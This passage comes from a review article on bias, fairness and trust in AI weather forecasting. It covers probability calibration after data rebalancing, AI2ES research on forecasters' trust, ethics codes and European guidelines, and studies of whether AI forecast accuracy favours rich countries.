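- A true chance of 10% is odds of 1/9. Multiplied by 99, that is 11, or a probability of 11/12, about 92%.
- A true chance of 1% is odds of 1/99. Multiplied by 99, that is 1, or a probability of 50%.

A model that raises an alarm at 50% will therefore raise one for every storm with more than a 1% chance of a tornado. The developer can correct this by dividing the model's odds by 99 and converting the result back into a probability. The correction works for data that the developer removed or duplicated at random. It is less reliable for SMOTE, which adds synthetic storms.

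Rebalancing doesn't change which storms look most dangerous, so a score based only on their ranking won't show that the probabilities are too high. A test on data that hasn't been rebalanced will show it, because only one in ten storms with a 92% forecast will produce a tornado. But developers sometimes rebalance the test data too, as McGovern and colleagues point out, and then the 92% forecast looks correct.

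### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, by Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues, sets out an agenda for research on how people decide whether to trust AI. For example, a forecaster who sees events forecast with 92% probability happen only one time in ten will soon stop believing the forecasts. *Risk Analysis* published the article online in November 2023 and in an issue the following year. It grew out of a virtual workshop that AI2ES held in August 2022 for 30 invited social, psychological, geophysical and computational scientists. Participants wrote short papers beforehand or summaries of the discussions, and most became co-authors. The article synthesizes earlier research and contains no new data.

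Trust is usually understood as an attitude of the user, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies this attitude. The AI modelers mostly came to the workshop with a version of this view, in which a trustworthy model is one that performs well and reliably. Trust is then "calibrated" if people rely on the model as much as its quality warrants. Others replied that trust is partly emotional and depends on the situation, so performance standards alone can't determine whether it is appropriate. The article leaves this dispute open. *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the article, takes the second side and describes trustworthiness as something the user assesses, in line with the institute's own definition.

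Bostrom and colleagues suggest using both views by investigating any gap between a model's measured quality and its users' trust. The standards may leave out something users care about, or the users' situation may differ from the one the standards were written for.

The research agenda has four parts:

- **Working with users:** Which users should developers consult, when and how often, and how does this affect trust?
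- **Measurement:** How does trust relate to confidence, and how do trust and performance influence each other over time?
- **Standards:** How do standards affect trust, and can a lack of trust show how to improve them?
- **Uncertainty:** Do earlier findings about communicating uncertainty also hold for AI?

The distinction between trust and confidence comes from research on risk. In one theory, trust is based on shared values and confidence is based on past performance, but people's answers to questions about the two are so closely related that researchers aren't sure they can be separated. Both also vary with the situation, so a forecaster may find a tool useful in general but have little confidence in it for a particular storm.

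Consulting users may be the hardest part in practice. Bostrom and colleagues divide users into "deep divers", who know something about AI and enjoy the details, and "surface skimmers", who just want to use the result. They expect surface skimmers to become the majority, but developers will find them the hardest to identify and recruit. Developers who consult only volunteers may therefore build a tool that mainly suits deep divers.

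### What makes forecasters trust AI

AI2ES had already begun work on the measurement questions. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022. Seven saw a new AI tool that predicts severe hail, and nine saw another new AI tool that predicts the type of storm, such as a long line or a rotating supercell. The forecasters rated their tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, thought aloud while reading six pieces of information about it, and then rated it again.

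The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters refused to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. Statistics on how well the tool's predictions had matched the weather made it seem more trustworthy to 14 of the 16 forecasters. All nine who could explore the storm-type predictions on an interactive website said this helped too. Information about the developers made the tool seem more trustworthy to 11 forecasters and made no difference to the other 5. These results did not differ meaningfully between interviews in which the researchers called the tool AI and those in which they called it "new guidance".

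Nearly everything the forecasters read raised their opinion of the tool. This result calls for caution because none of them saw a tool with poor results, so the study can't show whether they would have rated one lower. One hint that they might have is that two of the nine forecasters trusted the tool less because its developers had trained the storm-type model on output from one physics-based model and then applied it to output from another. However, four trusted it more after seeing the comparison.

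A high rating also didn't mean a forecaster was ready to use the tool. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but they still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Another said one or two uses wouldn't be enough. Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters' trust develops over time, from a first look, through study outside their forecasting duties, to use in real forecasts. The interviews cover only the beginning of that process.

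Since the late 2000s, a model used on the Texas coast has predicted when cold water will stun sea turtles, so that volunteers can rescue them and barges can stay out of the way. Barge operators first stopped in response to a forecast in January 2010, with 48 hours' notice, and the model now forecasts up to 120 hours ahead. McGovern and colleagues suggest in their January 2024 article that researchers could use the program to learn how people came to trust the model.

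Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, drew on interviews with 29 forecasters, the same 16 and another 13 who looked at a tool for coastal fog. According to the summary in McGovern (2025), *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, the forecasters were generally open to AI if it improved their forecasts. But they worried that it would miss rare events for lack of examples, and that people would rely on it in conditions not covered by its training data. Both worries also appear in the 2022 paper.

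An experiment in spring 2024, which McGovern also describes, provides the best evidence that trust and quality can diverge. Maria Madsen and colleagues asked forecasters and researchers to rate week-ahead forecasts from GraphCast, two other AI models and the GFS, the main US physics-based model. Participants rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on 4, though the two models' average ratings were statistically similar. Participants also preferred the GFS more often than it had the best objective scores, probably because its maps show more realistic detail.

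Realistic detail seems to have made participants in this study favor the physics-based forecast, whereas McGovern and colleagues had worried in 2022 that it would make people trust AI too much. The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the AI models, because participants judged every forecast against the GFS's own analysis of the weather.

### Two promised papers

In the 2022 paper, the researchers promised a follow-up with guiding principles, and in the 2024 paper they promised one on how to reduce bias. In 2024, they described methods for reducing bias as current work and said they wanted to adapt NIST's framework for managing AI risks to the Earth sciences. They also wrote that developers still needed help finding and removing bias, perhaps through guidelines. McGovern's 2025 talk includes neither follow-up, but a talk about trust could easily leave them out, so it remains unclear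 whether either was published.

Some of the promised content has appeared elsewhere. On ethics, McGovern and colleagues go further than the 2022 paper, arguing that duty or virtue could require protecting the most vulnerable people even when a comparison of costs and benefits would not.

The talk presents a procedure by Harrison and colleagues for developing tools together with forecasters. Developers begin by learning how forecasters work, for example by shadowing a shift. Forecasters then separate what a tool must do from what they would like it to do, and both groups return to earlier stages when problems arise. This partly answers the question of when to involve users. Harrison and colleagues add that a developer with an unconventional idea may do better to build a prototype first.

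The talk also introduces Extreme Weather Bench, a shared set of extreme events, observations and scores for testing AI weather models. McGovern helped develop it with Brightband, a company she advises. The fixed set of events makes it harder for developers to pick cases that favor their models, and the weather station observations let them test against data other than ERA5.

McGovern and colleagues call their classification a framework, which is fair if the word means a guide to where bias can enter. It isn't yet a framework for managing bias, because it doesn't cover how to measure most of the fourteen kinds, how much of each is acceptable or which to fix first. A developer who works through it will have a list of possible biases but will have to find the remedies separately. Some remedies are simple calculations, such as dividing the odds by 99, but a calculation like that can't fix a missing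 radar.

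## How others used and tested the papers (2022–2026)

By the end of 2023, a US National Academies workshop and a comment in *Nature* had used material from the 2022 paper, and its lead author had helped write a code of conduct for Earth scientists. People from AI2ES took part in all three. European guidelines from 2026, written by people outside the institute, cover many of the same problems without citing the 2022 or 2024 paper. Meanwhile, other researchers began to measure whether AI weather models work equally well for rich and poor countries.

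### A workshop, a code of conduct and *Nature*

Imme Ebert-Uphoff presented the paper's argument on a panel at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The proceedings, *Challenges and Risks of Using ML/AI for Earth System Science* (2022), include her examples of hail reports and missing sensors, along with the paper's map of radar coverage and the Black population. She worried that AI experts would make ethical decisions that Earth scientists should make. She wanted standard ways to document the biases in a dataset, and thought journals should require authors to disclose such choices.

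Another panelist, David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, supported the paper's claim about human choices with a more general argument. He said developers make value judgments before they build anything, because they have to decide which errors are acceptable and what counts as success. For example, a developer who minimizes the average error over a map has decided that a degree of error in a desert matters as much as a degree in a city. Danks also warned that AI can't solve every problem of sparse data, and that sometimes more instruments are needed.

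Later in 2022, the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society for Earth and space scientists, held workshops on AI ethics with NASA funding. The resulting report, *Ethical and Responsible Use of AI/ML* (Stall, Cervone and colleagues, 2023), included McGovern and her AI2ES colleague Christopher Wirz on its editorial team. Under its ten-point code, researchers should, among other things, look for sources of bias in how their data were collected, state what a model is and isn't for, and seek input from communities the model might affect. Under a separate code, scholarly organizations should step in where AI is causing harm. The editors rejected a pause in the use of AI, which some people were calling for at the time.

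The AGU report credits McGovern with defining the trustworthiness of AI as a willingness to take a risk by relying on another party. This is closer to a definition of trust, and the institute's papers had also blurred the distinction between trust and trustworthiness.

In November 2023, *Garbage in, garbage out* (Hanson, Stall and colleagues, 2023), a comment in *Nature* with Wirz among its seven authors, brought the argument to a much larger audience. It cited the 2022 paper for the claim that a model trained on tornado reports is "likely" to predict too many tornadoes in cities and too few in the countryside. McGovern and her co-authors had written only that such a model might do this, and the comment offers no new evidence for the stronger wording.

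Its discussion of data archives is more original. In 2020, AGU journals began enforcing a rule that authors must deposit their data, which was meant to make science more open. Most authors chose general archives such as Zenodo, which are free and quick. Specialist archives check the data and can record known limitations and biases, but this takes trained staff and usually several weeks. The rule therefore encouraged researchers to store data without the information that a later AI developer would need. This helps explain the problem described in the 2022 paper, that developers often don't know about flaws in their data.

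By early March 2026, the 2022 paper by McGovern and colleagues had 76 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, or about 19 a year. That is a respectable number, but it doesn't show how many of the citing researchers changed their methods and how many only mentioned the paper in an introduction.

Lukacz (2024), in *Developing AI for Weather Prediction*, studied the institute from an outside, sociological perspective and asked how its members used ethics to overcome mistrust of AI. Lukacz argues that they tailored the ethics of AI to the needs of weather science and to a national strategy of investing in the technology. This suggests a reason to read the 2022 list with some care, though it doesn't refute anything in it. An institute that wants people to trust AI might prefer to list problems that better AI can fix. However, the list also includes companies releasing AI too early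 and global products displacing local ones, which better AI wouldn't fix.

### The European guidelines

In early 2026, ECMWF published three white papers and a set of guidelines on ethical AI for forecasting. According to ECMWF's *Experts gather to chart an ethical course for AI in weather* (2026), the technology company Atos and the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS prepared them under a contract for Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital replica of the Earth. ECMWF's developers helped identify the issues that matter in forecasting.

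*Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) sorts its requirements by stage (data, model and operation) and marks each as something developers "must", "should" or "could" do. Nine requirements concern fairness, including checking whether the data represent different subgroups, testing the model region by region, and documenting biases that could affect uses such as flood warnings. Six of the nine are marked "should", three "could" and none "must". Developers must, however, restrict who can edit the training data and compare their model with physics-based forecasts. A team could therefore meet every mandatory requirement without finding out whether its model works worse in Africa than in Europe.

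The guidelines also suggest adding synthetic data for poorly covered groups if no other source exists. Schmidt and colleagues don't mention the 2024 paper's warning that developers can check synthetic data only where real data exist.

Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 paper is among the guidelines' 14 references. The white papers don't cite them either, although some cite other work by or about the institute. The first, Benn-Maksimovic, Schmidt and Mahendran (2026), *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain*, cites Lukacz's study of AI2ES. ECMWF's *Explainability and adversarial vulnerability in AI based weather forecasting systems* cites an article on trustworthy AI by Wirz and colleagues and a tutorial that McGovern co-wrote. ECMWF's *Robustness and Reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting* cites no AI2ES paper on bias or ethics. The contractors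 started from a Fraunhofer catalog for assessing AI of any kind, which suggests that much of the general advice in the AI2ES papers is available elsewhere. The AI2ES papers' more distinctive contribution is their detail about weather data, such as how hail reports cluster along roads.

Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues call physics-based models "by design fairer as the laws of physics apply everywhere equally", but a forecast also needs an estimate of the current weather, and that estimate is worse where there are few instruments. In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact*, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) cite Linsenmeier and Shrader's finding that temperature forecasts seven days ahead in rich countries are more accurate than forecasts one day ahead in poor ones. They say AI forecasting continues this gap, so physics-based forecasting evidently didn't prevent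 it.

An AI ethics group at EUMETNET, a network of 33 organizations that includes the national weather services, is now continuing the European work and preparing a common framework. In the United States, NSF did not renew the AI2ES grant in 2025, though it gave the institute a year to spend the remaining money. In 2022, AI2ES was the only NSF AI institute focused on environmental science, according to McGovern and colleagues.

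### Forecast errors in rich and poor countries

The 2022 paper argued that AI could serve some communities worse than others, but it didn't compare forecasts between countries. Masi and Balestriero (2025) made that comparison in *SAFE* for six AI weather models, including GraphCast, FuXi and NeuralGCM, which combines AI with physical equations. They checked forecasts from 2020, up to ten days ahead, against ERA5 for the temperature about 1.5 km up and a measure of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up.

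Masi and Balestriero calculated the RMSE separately for 231 countries and territories, 23 world regions, four income groups, and land and water, whereas developers usually report one error for the whole globe. They measured unfairness as both the difference between the highest and lowest group RMSE and the variance of the RMSE across groups. Both measures are zero if a model is equally accurate for every group.

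In 12-hour forecasts, four of the six models generally did worst in low-income countries. But by 48 hours, every model had larger errors in richer countries for both quantities, and the gap grew with lead time. At lead times of about a week or more, FuXi had the smallest gaps between groups.

These measures partly reflect overall accuracy. Suppose one model has errors of 2 K and 3 K in two regions, and a more accurate model has errors of 1 K and 1.5 K. The gap falls from 1 K to 0.5 K, so the second model counts as fairer, although in both models the error is 50% higher in one region than in the other. For the same reason, if the gap grows with lead time, that may be partly because all errors grow.

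Errors are probably larger in rich countries because their weather is harder to predict. Temperature and pressure change more from day to day outside the tropics, where most rich countries lie. Suppose the temperature typically differs from its long-term average by 5 K in a rich northern country and by 1.5 K in a poor tropical one. Always predicting the average, which takes no skill, would give errors of 5 K and 1.5 K. An AI model with errors of 2.5 K and 1.2 K would do worse in the rich country by Masi and Balestriero's measure, even though it removed half the error there and only a fifth in the poor country.

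Masi and Balestriero leave the causes to future research, so this explanation remains untested. They could test it by dividing each country's error by the error of always predicting the average. They also weight their results by area, so the empty north of Canada counts for much more than its population would justify. Because they didn't include a standard physics-based forecast, they can't show whether AI widened the gap or whether it was already as large without AI.

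### Who gained from the switch to AI

Olivetti and Messori (2025), in *Whose weather is it?*, did include such a baseline. They compared near-surface temperature and wind forecasts, including extremes, from ECMWF's AI model and its physics-based model. Using ERA5 as the truth, they checked where across the globe the AI model had the lower RMSE.

They set two criteria for fairness. One is that the AI model should be equally likely to improve the forecast in rich and poor places. The other is that income shouldn't predict improvement after accounting for factors such as latitude, longitude and elevation. They tested this with logistic regression, a method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. The AI model was better across most regions and income groups, but it didn't fully meet either criterion. On average it worked best in rich, densely populated places.

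This result is compatible with Masi and Balestriero's, because they compare the size of the errors, while this study compares how much the errors fall with a new model. Suppose a new AI model reduces the temperature error from 3.0 K to 2.5 K in a rich region, and from 1.5 K to 1.45 K in a poor one. The rich region still has the larger error, as in Masi and Balestriero's results, but its error fell by ten times as much.

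Olivetti and Messori counted how many places had better forecasts, not how much better the forecasts were. In this example, forecasts for both regions improved on average, but the poor region's average gain was only 0.05 K, so it probably has more places where the forecast got no better. Mozaffari and colleagues describe the result as greater improvements for wealthier regions, which goes slightly beyond what the two criteria measure.

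The way developers train these models may help explain the pattern. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that minimizing the average squared error favors regions with a lot of data, mainly in the global North. This doesn't quite follow for a model trained on ERA5, which has values for every place, even those with few instruments. But minimizing squared error does favor places with large errors. Reducing an error from 3.0 K to 2.5 K lowers the squared error by 2.75, whereas reducing one from 1.5 K to 1.0 K lowers it by only 1.25. The same half-degree improvement therefore lowers the squared error more than twice as much in a region with changeable weather, so rich countries can benefit without any developer intending it.

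Olivetti and Messori see this as a reason for optimism, because developers can change such design choices. For instance, they could give more weight to places where the model performs badly. That would help if those places had too little weight before, but where ERA5 is wrong, the extra weight would make the model reproduce the error more closely.

In a follow-up test by ECMWF, *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) compared an AI model's forecasts of temperature near the ground in the summer of 2025 with those of a physics-based model. They calculated the share of all places where the AI model did better, then the same share for land, low-lying areas, high-income areas and cities, and divided each by the overall share. If the AI model did better at 70% of all places but 63% of high-income ones, for example, the result for high-income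 areas would be 0.9.

In the northern hemisphere, elevation mattered most, perhaps because more weather stations are on low ground. The effects of income and cities were weaker and seemed to follow the results for land in general. High-income areas had the lowest ratio of the four, so this test doesn't confirm that AI favors the rich.

It isn't a good test of that question, though. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues left out the tropics, where many of the poorest countries are. They also compared high-income areas with everywhere else, including oceans, rather than with poor areas. Their threshold for high income was only about $8,100 per person, adjusted for local prices, so many middle-income countries counted as high-income.

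In Olivetti and Messori's comparison, the AI model beat the physics-based one in most places, rich and poor. Most poor places therefore got a better forecast than before, though they may still have received less than their share of the benefit. That would be a different kind of injustice from the one in criminal justice, where AI left some people worse off.

### A check against African weather stations

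All three studies used ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather as the truth, so they would miss errors that the AI models learned from it. Such errors are most likely where there are few observations, so the studies may overstate the quality of forecasts for poor countries.

Ciira wa Maina and his team at the Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya avoided this problem by comparing GraphCast's forecasts with measurements from more than 100 African weather stations. Russo (2026) reports that the errors in temperature and rainfall were about twice as large as is typical for Europe. This suggests the opposite of Masi and Balestriero's result, but the team looked at rain and temperature where people live rather than conditions high in the atmosphere.

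The comparison with Europe is rough because the team compared its own results with typical European figures, not with results from an identical test on European stations. Russo also gives no results for a physics-based forecast at the African stations, so GraphCast could be the best forecast available there even with twice the European error.

### Cheap forecasts and access

Supporters of AI forecasting reply that it makes good forecasts available to countries that cannot afford a supercomputer. This argument is strong because trained models are cheap to run and many of the best are free. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues note that producing a forecast has never been easier, but they worry that users will struggle to choose among so many.

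Mozaffari and colleagues dispute that this makes forecasting more democratic. They extend the 2024 paper's idea of systemic and structural bias to the whole process, from the choice of problems to the use of the forecasts. Training a leading model still takes computers and engineers that are concentrated in rich countries and a few large companies. Even running models in the cloud depends on large AI data centers, which only 32 countries have. A poor country may therefore get a forecast that it can't adapt and that nobody designed for its weather.

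Maina's project is evidence for both sides. Because Google DeepMind had released GraphCast, a Kenyan team could run it and discover how badly it performed in Africa. The team had skilled researchers and good local data, but it needed a Swiss supercomputer, which it used through a program to widen access to computing. Maina's next step would be to train GraphCast further on African data, which will again require a supercomputer.

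The disagreement is partly about what "democratic" means. If it means that more people get useful forecasts, cheap AI is clearly progress, even if rich countries gain more. Mozaffari and colleagues also want poorer countries to have an equal part in deciding what to build, which free downloads don't provide. They add that a forecast is of little use to someone without solid shelter, and that almost no rigorous evidence shows AI early-warning systems improve people's health. They suggest that in some places governments would do more good by spending the money on basic public health.
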